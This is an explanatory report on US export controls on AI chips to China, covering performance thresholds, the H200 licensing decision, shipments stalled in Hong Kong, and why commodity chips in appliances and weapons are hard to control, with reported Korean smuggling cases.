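# Chip export controls and how restricted semiconductors still reach China

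## What US chip controls forbid and what they allow

An export control forbids sending certain goods, software or technology abroad without government permission. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the processors that companies use to train and run advanced AI models, with China as the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the rules and grants licences, which permit particular shipments. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the aims as keeping the American lead in advanced chips and slowing China's development of rival capabilities, including in defence and intelligence.

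The controls have always allowed some chip sales to China, and most chips need no licence. Some powerful chips need a licence that BIS may well grant, and BIS normally refuses licences for the most powerful ones. The boundaries between these groups have changed nearly every year. In December 2025 President Donald Trump loosened the controls considerably by allowing sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip more than three times over the main legal threshold. A year later few H200s had entered mainland China, in large part because of the Chinese government.

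### From a chip to a data centre

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the most widely used ones, and AMD is its main American rival. Neither owns a chip factory. Their advanced products are made by TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC etches the circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. A packaging plant then mounts each die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds the processor data quickly enough to keep it busy.

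Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro fit the finished chips, commonly eight at a time, into servers, which are cabinet-mounted computers with their own ordinary processors, cooling and network links. A data centre operator installs the servers in rows and wires them together so that thousands of chips can work on one calculation. The operator may use this computing power itself or rent it to customers in other countries. A chip may cross several borders and change hands several times before anyone trains a model on it, and Nvidia may deal directly with only the first buyer.

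### Why American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The United States can restrict a Taiwanese-made chip under the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to items made abroad that meet two conditions. The item must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product, and it must be going to a destination or recipient the rule covers. Advanced foundries depend on American design software and on American machines for depositing, etching and inspecting material, so nearly every advanced chip meets the first condition. BIS first used the rule aggressively in 2020, when, according to the Congressional Research Service, it covered any firm that used US technology to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. In 2022 BIS wrote a version for advanced computing chips in general.

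US law can require a licence for an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer. An export takes an item out of the United States, as when an American firm ships a server from California to Malaysia. A re-export takes it from one foreign country to another, as when the Malaysian buyer sends the server on to Shenzhen. An in-country transfer changes the item's user or use within one foreign country, as when the Malaysian buyer sells the server to the company next door.

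Whether an export needs a licence depends on the product, the user and the use. Product controls work through the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of technical descriptions that covers advanced chips and the computers containing them. User controls work mainly through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry. Use controls apply when the seller knows, or has reason to know, that an item will serve a forbidden purpose such as weapons development. In November 2026, BIS added a use control covering data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

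The Entity List's weakness is that a listing covers only the organisation it names, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has often listed only parts of a firm and particular subsidiaries. The Congressional Research Service notes that some Chinese firms restructured around their listings, and that unlisted firms may help listed ones. For AI chips, BIS has a broader test that applies whether or not a company is listed. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an advanced chip needs a licence if the company it is for, or that company's ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese wherever it puts its servers.

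BIS applies different review policies to licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal. Under "case-by-case" review, BIS weighs each application against stated conditions. Much of the policy change since 2025 has moved chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review without removing the licence requirement.

### Lawful sale, leakage, diversion and smuggling

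Public argument about chips in China often treats legally different events as the same. The roughly 10,000 H200s that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, received in the summer of 2026 were sold lawfully under American licences.

Leakage is the broadest term, covering any route, lawful or not, by which a chip or its compute reaches a Chinese user whom the controls were meant to exclude. A possible case emerged in November 2026, when ChinaTechNews's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) described procurement records from October. The buyer had close ties to the People's Liberation Army and was on a US export blacklist. A purchase record shows who bought the chips, but not whether they were resold from a licensed shipment or came from one that never had a licence.

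Diversion means sending goods on to a buyer or country other than the one declared at sale. According to the Congressional Research Service, US authorities accused some of the Chinese firms added to the Entity List in September 2025 of supplying controlled chipmaking equipment to SMIC, which could not have bought it freely. Smuggling means moving controlled chips into China in breach of export law, and it often begins with diversion. One sign of smuggling is the price of servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Sellers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan (close to $3 million) for one in October 2026, according to a Reuters informant quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Washington had opened sales of the H200 to Chinese buyers but not Blackwell, so a seller who actually had such a server in stock had very likely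 obtained it through smuggling.

### How the rules measure a chip

The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits used to represent each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but halving the bit length usually lets a chip do about twice as many operations a second. Multiplying operations per second by bit length therefore keeps a manufacturer from making a chip look faster or slower by quoting its speed at a different precision. If the result differs between precisions, the highest one counts.

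Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Its 16-bit rate of about 990 trillion gives the same result when multiplied by 16. Nvidia's brochures also list a rate twice as high, which assumes the chip skips zeros in the data, but the regulation uses the "dense" rate, which does not assume this. The H100's TPP is about 3.3 times the main threshold of 4,800.

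| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Against the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 624 | about 5,000 | slightly above |
| H800 | 1,979 | about 15,800 | 3.3 times |
| H100 | 1,979 | about 15,800 | 3.3 times |
| H200 | 1,979 | about 15,800 | 3.3 times |
| H20 | 296 | about 2,400 | about half |

If BIS limited only TPP, a manufacturer could evade the control by selling small chips that each fall below 4,800, and the buyer could wire more of them together to make up the difference. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the same control as one above 4,800 if its density reaches 5.92. A further band covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A designer who wants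 to stay under all of these limits has to make the chip slower and also spread its remaining performance over a large, expensive die.

The H20 shows how close to these limits a designer can get. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400, and its die of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9, just under 3.2. The H100, with a die of the same size, has a density above 19. Part of the rule also depends on whether a chip is designed or marketed for data centres, which matters for gaming cards.

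TPP does not measure memory, which matters more than arithmetic for some work. When a trained model answers a user, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so memory speed often limits how fast the model responds. The H20 moves about 4 terabytes a second to and from its memory, against 3.35 for the H100, even though its TPP is less than a sixth as high. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and moves 4.8 terabytes a second. Comparing chips by TPP alone therefore misses the H200's advantage over the H100 and understates how useful the H20 is for running trained models.

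### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both fast at calculating and fast at exchanging data with other chips. The calculation limit was equivalent to today's limit of 4,800, and the communication limit was 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with two products for China. The A800 was an A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was an H100 with the same kind of cut. Their processors were about as fast as the originals, and Nvidia sold both lawfully.

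BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the communication test and relying on TPP and performance density, which brought both the A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, this time reducing computing power and keeping the fast memory. BIS extended the controls to HBM and more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, and tightened its foundry rules in January 2025.

That same January, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to limit the flow of chips to China through third countries. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners were exempt from licensing. Most other countries could import chips under caps on total computing power or through approved data centres. China, Russia and a few others faced a presumption of denial. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the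 rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that the rule "has never been enforced", so accounts that credit the tiers with cutting off supplies or blame them for lost sales are mistaken.

In April 2025 the administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 to China (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement covered chips matching the H20's memory bandwidth or its communication speed, neither of which TPP measures. In July the administration said it would let the sales resume, and in August BIS granted licences on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two legal difficulties with that arrangement: the Constitution prohibits federal taxes on exports, and the export control statute bars BIS from charging licence fees. Some former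 officials objected that the government was trading a national security decision for revenue.

### The H200 decision and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The government would again take a share, now 25%, but would collect it differently. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and under the arrangement they pass through the United States for inspection before going to China. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the payment as an import duty on the chips' entry into the United States. The detour makes little commercial sense, but it turns what looked like a tax on exports into a tariff on imports, a more familiar kind of levy.

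The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into a rule in January 2026. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, but the B200, Blackwell's main data centre chip, exceeds the first with a TPP of about 36,000.

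An applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the chip production capacity available to US customers, that the Chinese purchaser has compliance procedures and screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. An Associated Press report in Newsday also lists a ban on military use and a cap on China's imports of the chips at half the number US customers buy. The tests and the cap are fairly easy to check at the point of sale, but the military-use ban is harder to check because it depends on what happens after delivery inside Chinese data centres, where American officials have little access.

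As of December 2026, chips below the performance limits can generally go to ordinary Chinese customers without a licence, unless an Entity List or end-use restriction applies. The H20 needs a licence despite its low TPP. The H200 and MI325X also need licences, which BIS considers case by case. Blackwell and newer data centre chips remain closed to Chinese buyers in practice. The strongest Nvidia product on open sale appears to be the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation graphics card that the company sells as compliant with the controls. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore* calls it the most powerful Nvidia product these firms can legally obtain, which is true only if licensed H200s are excluded.

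### Who received approval

For most of 2026 the licences were secret, as export licences usually are. On 19 November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a power under the 2018 export control statute to publish the application records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to the Reuters account in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

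These records are better evidence than the figures reported earlier. In May, The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that each licence allowed up to 75,000 chips, and in August the Financial Times reported an allowance of up to 100,000 per company. Neither number matches Tencent's 150,000, but both reports could still have been right when they appeared, because a company may hold more than one licence and the committee's total includes AMD chips as well as Nvidia's.

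All four of those companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. That list is separate from the Entity List, and being on it does not by itself block a chip export, so BIS could approve the sales without breaking its own rules. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the AI chips sent to China had gone to such firms. The four named allocations add up to 31% of the total, but they are approvals, and nobody has published a matching list of deliveries. The Commerce Department replied that the January rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and AMD said it complies with US export law.

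The administration cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to New Matrix, a firm then 17 months old, for assembly into AI computers, according to a widely repeated New York Times investigation that The Business Times republished on 8 November as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). At the firm's listed address, in an industrial park on the north-west edge of Beijing, reporters found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, and the park's property managers had no record of it. Corporate records tied its owners to a private equity fund that Washington put on a trade blacklist in 2024, and two analysts who studied the records believed New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund.

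The analysts said only that New Matrix might be a front, and an empty office does not prove that it is. The investigation also did not show that New Matrix passed any chips to a forbidden user. But the question is more serious than it would be for an ordinary customer, because an assembler passes its servers on to others and the controls rely on it to screen the next buyer. It is hard to see how BIS could have had much confidence in the screening procedures of a firm that reporters could not find at its own address. The House Foreign Affairs Committee alleges more broadly that Nvidia's applications proposed to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to complete its sales.

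### What has arrived, and what Beijing blocks

In late February, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s in China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-May, about ten Chinese companies were cleared to buy the chips, but none had reached China. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

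The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by mid-August. By November, a Reuters source was saying that "several" major internet companies had received about 10,000 each. That suggests a total in the tens of thousands inside mainland China, but the estimate relies on anonymous sources, and no government has published a count.

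A much larger number seems to have stopped just short of the mainland. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. This figure is hard to square with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, which include the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be only $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips. On the unofficial Chinese market in late 2025, an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan, or roughly $35,000 a chip. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, Nvidia's revenue would cover some 70,000 to 100,000 chips. Earlier quarters can hardly make up the gap, given what Kessler said in July. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked many of the stored chips as sales, or the sources' number is too high.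 Nvidia did not respond to Reuters' questions about the stockpile, and until better evidence appears, the 600,000 figure deserves less confidence than the revenue figure.

Whether the stockpiled chips count as delivered to China depends on whose rules apply. US export law has treated Hong Kong as part of China since the end of 2020, so under US rules a chip that lands there has already been exported to China. Chinese customs treats Hong Kong as outside the mainland, so it can still refuse to let the same chip in.

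Chinese officials have used that border deliberately. In the spring they told companies to wait. In July, according to The Information, they said that firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips, and officials wanted firms to put Chinese processors first for inference, the work of running a finished model. By August regulators were telling companies to keep the rest of their H200s outside the mainland, with Hong Kong as a permitted destination. Analysts cited in *Game-changer* (Feng, 2026) saw the July opening as an attempt to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while self-sufficiency remained the goal. That reading fits the pattern, since the H200 outperforms the Chinese alternatives and is most useful for training, while keeping foreign chips out of inference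 leaves those orders to domestic manufacturers.

The policy has raised prices for Chinese firms. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China was offered at more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s were entering through intermediaries and indirect routes. If those chips left American control under a valid licence and stayed with an approved user, their arrival violates Chinese import restrictions but not American law. A Chinese customs seizure of H200s is therefore not, by itself, evidence that US controls failed.

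Beijing has seemed more willing to allow in weaker chips. In September the industry ministry asked large technology companies how many RTX Pro 5500s they planned to buy, which The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) took as a signal that Beijing might approve the purchases. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then ordered more than 3 million of the cards, worth more than $35 billion at list price. Supply was the constraint on these sales. Stan's *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026) reported that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, which would mean 150,000 to 300,000 cards.

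Since then, H200 shipments have also stopped on the American side. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia announced the halt before Mast published the licence records. The January rule permitting the sales remained in force.

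## Ordinary chips in calculators, appliances and other consumer goods

There appears to be no documented case of China getting around the chip controls by importing restricted semiconductors inside calculators, washing machines or other everyday goods. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes several prosecutions for smuggling AI chips to China, in which the defendants allegedly used front companies and invented customers. None was accused of hiding chips in consumer products.

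The idea also reverses the usual direction of trade. China assembles most of the world's phones and laptops, so chips mostly enter the country as loose components and leave it inside finished goods. A smuggler could in principle hide an AI chip inside another product's casing, but the buyer would get only the bare chip. An H100, which draws up to 700 watts according to Nvidia, works only on a board that can power, cool and connect it. The chips normally found in calculators and appliances are legal to ship to China and useless for advanced AI.

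### How many calculators equal an H100

The TI-84 Plus CE, a graphing calculator common in American schools, runs at 48 MHz, which means that its processor goes through 48 million cycles a second. Suppose that it completes one 8-bit operation in every cycle. The H100's dense rate, according to Nvidia's datasheet, is 1,979 trillion a second, so the number of calculators needed to match one H100 on paper is:

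1,979 trillion ÷ 48 million ≈ 41 million

The calculator has a total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses, of about 0.0004, so it would take 12.5 million of them to reach the main threshold of 4,800. Matching the TPP of one H100 would take 41 million calculators, which would cost $4.1 billion at an assumed price of $100 each. In late 2025, a Chinese buyer could have bought more than 100,000 H200s for that amount at unofficial market prices, and each H200 has the same TPP as an H100.

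One operation per cycle is a generous assumption. According to CE Programming's *Calculator Hardware Overview*, a guide for people who write software for the device, the processor spends about two-thirds of its time stalled, waiting for memory, which raises the number of calculators needed to about 124 million. The models sold in 2015 stalled about 85% of the time, so it would take about 275 million of those. The processor also has no circuits for floating-point numbers, the format most AI training uses, so software has to build each such calculation out of many simpler steps. A newer model, released in April 2026, runs at 156 MHz, and even at one operation per cycle it would take about 13 million of them.

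Memory would be another obstacle because it would be split into 41 million separate pieces. Texas Instruments, which makes the TI-84, lists 154 kilobytes of available working memory, so 41 million calculators would have about 6.3 terabytes in total, nearly 80 times the H100's 80 gigabytes. A language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, just fits on one H100 if each parameter is stored in a single byte. The same model would fill about 455,000 calculators and leave no room for a program or intermediate results.

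To produce each word, such a model multiplies lists of numbers by a series of large grids of parameters. A grid of 8,192 by 8,192 parameters, a typical size for such a model, would fill about 436 calculators. Each calculator would need all the results from the previous step to finish its part, and would then have to send its own results to every calculator working on the next step. The model goes through hundreds of these steps per word. Training requires more communication, because the processors must repeatedly combine their corrections to the parameters.

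The H100's links to neighbouring chips carry 900 gigabytes a second. A calculator that moved one byte per cycle would transfer 48 megabytes a second, about 19,000 times less, and would have no cycles left for arithmetic. It also has a single USB port, and the supplied cable connects it to only one other calculator. Almost all the calculators would spend almost all their time waiting for data.

Phones come much closer in raw arithmetic speed. Apple advertised 35 trillion operations a second for the AI circuits in its most expensive iPhones of 2023, so fewer than 60 of those phones match an H100 on paper. But their USB connections are about 700 times slower than the H100's links, and nobody would need to smuggle them into China, which already assembles most of them. High-end gaming cards are the one consumer product with a chip powerful enough to matter, and workshops can rebuild them for AI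 servers.

### What consumer goods contain

Most chips in consumer goods are commodity chips, which are cheap, widely sold and usually made with older manufacturing processes. In a washing machine, a sensor produces a voltage that varies with the water temperature, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns that voltage into a number. A microcontroller, a small complete computer on one chip, reads the number and switches off the heater when the water is hot enough. Other chips regulate the power supply and drive the motor. Cars, factory machines, medical devices and weapons use the same kinds of chips.

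China buys ordinary chips in enormous quantities. It imported 591.7 billion integrated circuits in 2025 for 3.04 trillion yuan, or about $425 billion, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). That was about a sixth of its spending on imported goods and over 40% more than it spent on crude oil. The average imported chip cost 5.1 yuan, about 72 US cents, and most probably cost less, since the total includes expensive processors and memory.

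In addition to these imports, Chinese factories made 484.3 billion chips in 2025, and China exported 349.5 billion. Adding imports to production and subtracting exports does not give an exact count of the chips used in China, because some chips cross the border more than once before they go into a product.

China needs ordinary chips because it assembles much of the world's electronics. In 2025 its factories made 1.54 billion mobile phones, 332 million computers, 203 million colour televisions and 109 million refrigerators. Counterpoint Research's *Why Trump's tariff turmoil is not pushing Apple closer to the US* (2025) estimates that China produced 64% of the world's smartphones, 79% of its laptops and 72% of its televisions in 2024. The Hinrich Foundation's *China smartphone producers take on the world* cites a lower estimate, in which China's share of smartphone assembly fell from 80%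 in 2020 to around 50% in 2023 as Apple and several Chinese brands moved some production abroad.

By value, China's share of world trade in finished electronics is smaller than these production shares. The trade magazine Dataweek reports that China shipped $622 billion of finished electronics in 2023, roughly 30% of the world total. The shares aren't directly comparable, because trade figures leave out Chinese-made phones sold in China and cover many products besides phones, laptops and televisions. Even so, Rhodium Group's *China and the Future of Global Supply Chains* found that for more than 15 years China had exported more laptops, tablets and mobile phones than all other countries combined, although its share of electronics exports had slipped since 2014.

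China is the largest exporter of finished electronics, but its factories still rely heavily on foreign parts, according to the Global Electronics Association, an industry body. Many of the chips that enter China soon leave again inside finished goods. The country exported 751 million phones in 2025, nearly half the number it made. Any rule that stopped ordinary chips from entering China would therefore also interrupt the supply of phones and appliances to Americans and Europeans.

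### Why most commodity chips need no licence

Most commodity chips can go to China without a licence because they do not meet any technical description that requires one. The Commerce Control List describes chips by measurable properties, such as processing performance for AI chips or sampling speed for converters, and an ordinary microcontroller falls far below the limits. BIS still has jurisdiction over American-made microcontrollers, but it puts most of them in a residual category called EAR99 or in lightly controlled categories that do not require a licence for an ordinary Chinese buyer. Brian Burke, a lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, said suppliers routinely sell mature chips to China.

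Finished goods made outside the United States raise even fewer legal difficulties. Khan (2020) explains in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* that US export law can apply to a foreign-made product because of its American parts, but only if they exceed a certain share of the product's value, which was 25% for ordinary chips going to China. A rice cooker made in Malaysia with a dollar's worth of American microcontrollers therefore falls outside the rules. This allowance would not cover an H100 hidden in the same rice cooker, because the hidden chip is not part of the product.

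A chip that normally needs no export licence can require one because of who is buying it or how it will be used. For example, an American company can ship 100,000 50-cent microcontrollers to a washing-machine factory in Qingdao without asking BIS. It needs a licence to ship them to Huawei, because Huawei's Entity List entry covers every item under BIS's jurisdiction. Khan found that the entries for several other Chinese firms, including the supercomputer maker Sugon, were equally broad.

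Military controls can also apply to a company that is on no list. Khan notes that they cover military uses of some otherwise uncontrolled items, even when the user is a private firm. In 2020 they extended to many types of processor, though probably not to graphics chips. If our microcontroller company knows that a private machine shop in Xi'an will put its parts into missile guidance units, it may need a licence to sell them to the shop, even though it could sell the same parts to the washing-machine factory without one.

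In practice, the supplier often does not know where its chips end up. Chipmakers sell much of their output through distributors, which resell it to other distributors and small manufacturers. A part may pass through several warehouses before anyone solders it to a board, and the first seller sees only an order for a common component from a company that regularly buys such parts. The rule works best against a supplier that deals directly with a military customer or ignores obvious warning signs.

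Russia faces much wider restrictions than China. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, BIS brought in controls meant to keep both commodity and advanced chips out of Russia and Belarus. Most sales of American chips to Russia are now forbidden or need a licence that BIS often refuses.

### Converters flown from South Korea

The main chips in a suspected South Korean smuggling case were export-controlled and not cheap, though the case is sometimes cited as evidence that cheap chips leak into China. The Korea Times' *2 Koreans caught for suspected smuggling of US chips to China* (2024) reports that, according to the customs agency, two officials of an electronics distributor allegedly sent 96,000 American-made chips to China without declaring them, in 144 air shipments between August 2020 and August 2023. About 53,000 of the chips, worth 11.8 billion won, were "strategic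 items", which Korean law bars from export without government permission.

Tom's Hardware's *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China* identifies the parts as analogue-to-digital converters, and Asia Financial, citing a Business Korea report, says that such chips are used in communication relays. Tom's Hardware valued the 53,000 chips at $11.6 million, apparently because it confused won with dollars. At the exchange rate in the Korea Times report, 11.8 billion won was about $8.8 million, or $167 per chip. That is about 230 times the average price of the chips China imported in 2025.

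Fast analog-to-digital converters cost more because they can do more demanding work. A converter in a thermostat may measure a voltage a few times a second, and one in a microphone tens of thousands of times. A modern radar or military radio receiver may need hundreds of millions of measurements a second, each precise enough to pick out a faint signal. Export controls therefore restrict converters based on speed and precision, and don't cover the slow ones in household products.

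According to Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Dealer Company Smuggling 'Semiconductor IC Chips' to China Caught by Customs*, the manufacturer supplied the chips in Korea only through official agents, who had to obtain a statement from the final user and a pledge not to re-export. The distributor allegedly evaded these controls by working with a real maker of telecoms equipment, which ordered more chips than it needed. The distributor then packed the surplus in small quantities and labelled the parcels as samples. An average parcel would have held about 670 chips.

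Investigators also accused the two men of disguising the payments. The men allegedly exported semiconductor parts worth about 4 million won to Hong Kong, declared them at 7.5 billion won, and used the false invoices to bring their proceeds into Korea through banks. Customs referred the men to prosecutors, but these remain allegations. The shipments began two years before the October 2022 AI chip controls, so those controls cannot have created this trade.

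Busan customs described a similar operation, according to Asia Business Daily's *High-Performance Semiconductors Banned from Export to Hong Kong, Smuggling Operators Caught*. A man in his forties allegedly sent more than 36,000 American converters, worth 5.1 billion won, to Hong Kong in 22 shipments between February 2020 and November 2021. He declared them as printed circuit boards or as cheap semiconductors at about a hundredth of their real price. Customs persuaded a court to freeze his apartment before any indictment. It is unclear from the article who received the converters in Hong Kong or whether they went on to the mainland.

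These two are the closest documented cases to the calculator story. In both, the alleged smugglers passed off valuable chips as ordinary electronics, as samples in the first case and as circuit boards or cheap chips in the second. Neither account mentions consumer goods. False labels have an advantage over hiding places because a customs officer who opens a box marked as samples or cheap chips will find chips, and must read the part numbers and know the prices to notice anything wrong.

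### Commodity chips in weapons

The best public evidence that ordinary chips matter for weapons comes from Ukraine, where investigators have taken apart Russian missiles and drones. Gerut reports that Ukraine's National Agency for Corruption Prevention found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, including the Kh-101 cruise missile, and traced 72% of the components to the United States. A September 2024 report from a US Senate subcommittee concluded that American technology for Russian weapons frequently passes through smuggling networks in China, so these parts can pass through Chinese traders as well as end up with them.

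A missile must read its sensors, work out its position and move its control surfaces, and processors much older and slower than an H100 can do all of that. Its guidance system can depend on a part that costs a few dollars and has a TPP close to zero. TPP measures how much a chip contributes to large calculations, so it is a poor guide to this kind of military value.

In May 2022 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing that Ukrainians had reported finding Russian military equipment full of semiconductors from dishwashers and refrigerators. Her account is second-hand. Russian manufacturers may have stripped appliances for chips when other supplies ran short, but an appliance-grade chip in a tank does not prove it, because distributors sell the same models loose and a chip's markings normally show its maker and model but not whether it was previously used in an appliance.

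The Russian reports also offer little evidence about how China gets its chips. A Russian factory that cannot buy a microcontroller legally might have reason to pull one out of a washing machine, but a Chinese factory can order the same microcontroller by the thousand. A military supplier in China can often do so too, through a civilian distributor.

Evidence about Chinese military purchasing mostly concerns more advanced parts. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 study by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined public purchasing records from 2020. It identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's orders, nearly all designed by American companies. The military-linked university that bought H200s in 2026 was also buying American-designed AI chips. These records are good evidence that Chinese military buyers want American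 chips and can find sellers, but they don't show how many American microcontrollers or power chips are in China's own missiles. Public tenders are also unlikely to list a 50-cent part, because a contractor would normally buy it as one of thousands of components for a finished system.

Ukrainian citizens allege in a Texas lawsuit that Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser breached their duties by letting components reach Russian missiles and drones that injured them. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that they did not make the sales themselves. Mouser denied the allegations and said it was committed to complying with all applicable export controls.

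### Should the United States control them?

Supporters of controls cite the wreckage of Russian missiles in Ukraine. If American chips help those missiles reach Ukrainian cities, they argue, chips sold to China today could help Chinese missiles reach American ships in a future war. Greg Thomas, who runs ChainSentry, a company that monitors unofficial chip markets, told Gerut that an adversary on the battlefield should have to "bring their own game, not ours". On this view, even an imperfect ban could raise a military manufacturer's costs, force it to redesign boards around unfamiliar parts, and leave it with counterfeit or unreliable components.

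The main objection to controlling ordinary chips is that the military share of the trade is too small to isolate. As a hypothetical example, if China built 10,000 missiles in a year and put 500 imported chips in each, it would need 5 million chips, or about one in every 118,000 it imported in 2025. A control strict enough to stop those 5 million would have to stop or inspect nearly all the others, and a looser one would leave the missile factories with plenty of suppliers. AI chips are easier to control in this respect, since a useful AI data centre needs thousands of expensive processors that only a few companies design.

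Chinese buyers could also turn to other suppliers, since many countries, including China, make microcontrollers and power chips. Congress acknowledged in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that one country's controls on widely available items "generally are less effective". Joint controls like those Western allies ran during the Cold War would cover more of the supply, but not chips made in China.

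China exported 179.4 billion chips in the first half of 2026, worth $177 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*. Their value rose by more than 96% in a year, mainly because memory prices surged, and the average chip was worth about a dollar. The total somewhat overstates what Chinese companies can supply on their own, since South Korean firms run large memory plants in China. It also does not show that a Chinese part exists for every American one. But China exports about a billion chips a day, so it could probably find enough simple ones for its armed forces.

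Huawei's experience suggests that a large buyer can adapt. Khan reports that the company stockpiled American components for a year before BIS added it to the Entity List in 2019, and that its phones later contained fewer of them. Some American and foreign chip firms kept supplying Huawei by manufacturing abroad, until BIS tightened the rules in 2020. Huawei found advanced chips much harder to replace than simple ones.

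Russia is the closest there is to a test of a broad ban, and the result is discouraging. According to the Senate subcommittee, despite controls by the United States and its allies, Russia imported $8.8 billion of goods between January and October 2023 that it needed for military production. The controls may still have raised prices and delayed deliveries, which the import total doesn't measure. But Russia is a much smaller buyer than China and makes few chips of its own, so a similar ban on China would very likely be less effective and cost the countries imposing it far more.

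A narrower policy, aimed at chips such as fast converters, looks more promising. Fast converters have few makers and obvious military uses, and at more than $100 each they are valuable enough for a distributor to ask every customer what they are for. The United States and South Korea already control them on that basis. But the Korean agents did collect end-user statements, and if the customs account is right, one legitimate customer still kept the chips reaching China for three years by ordering more than it needed.

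## Gaming graphics cards turned into AI hardware

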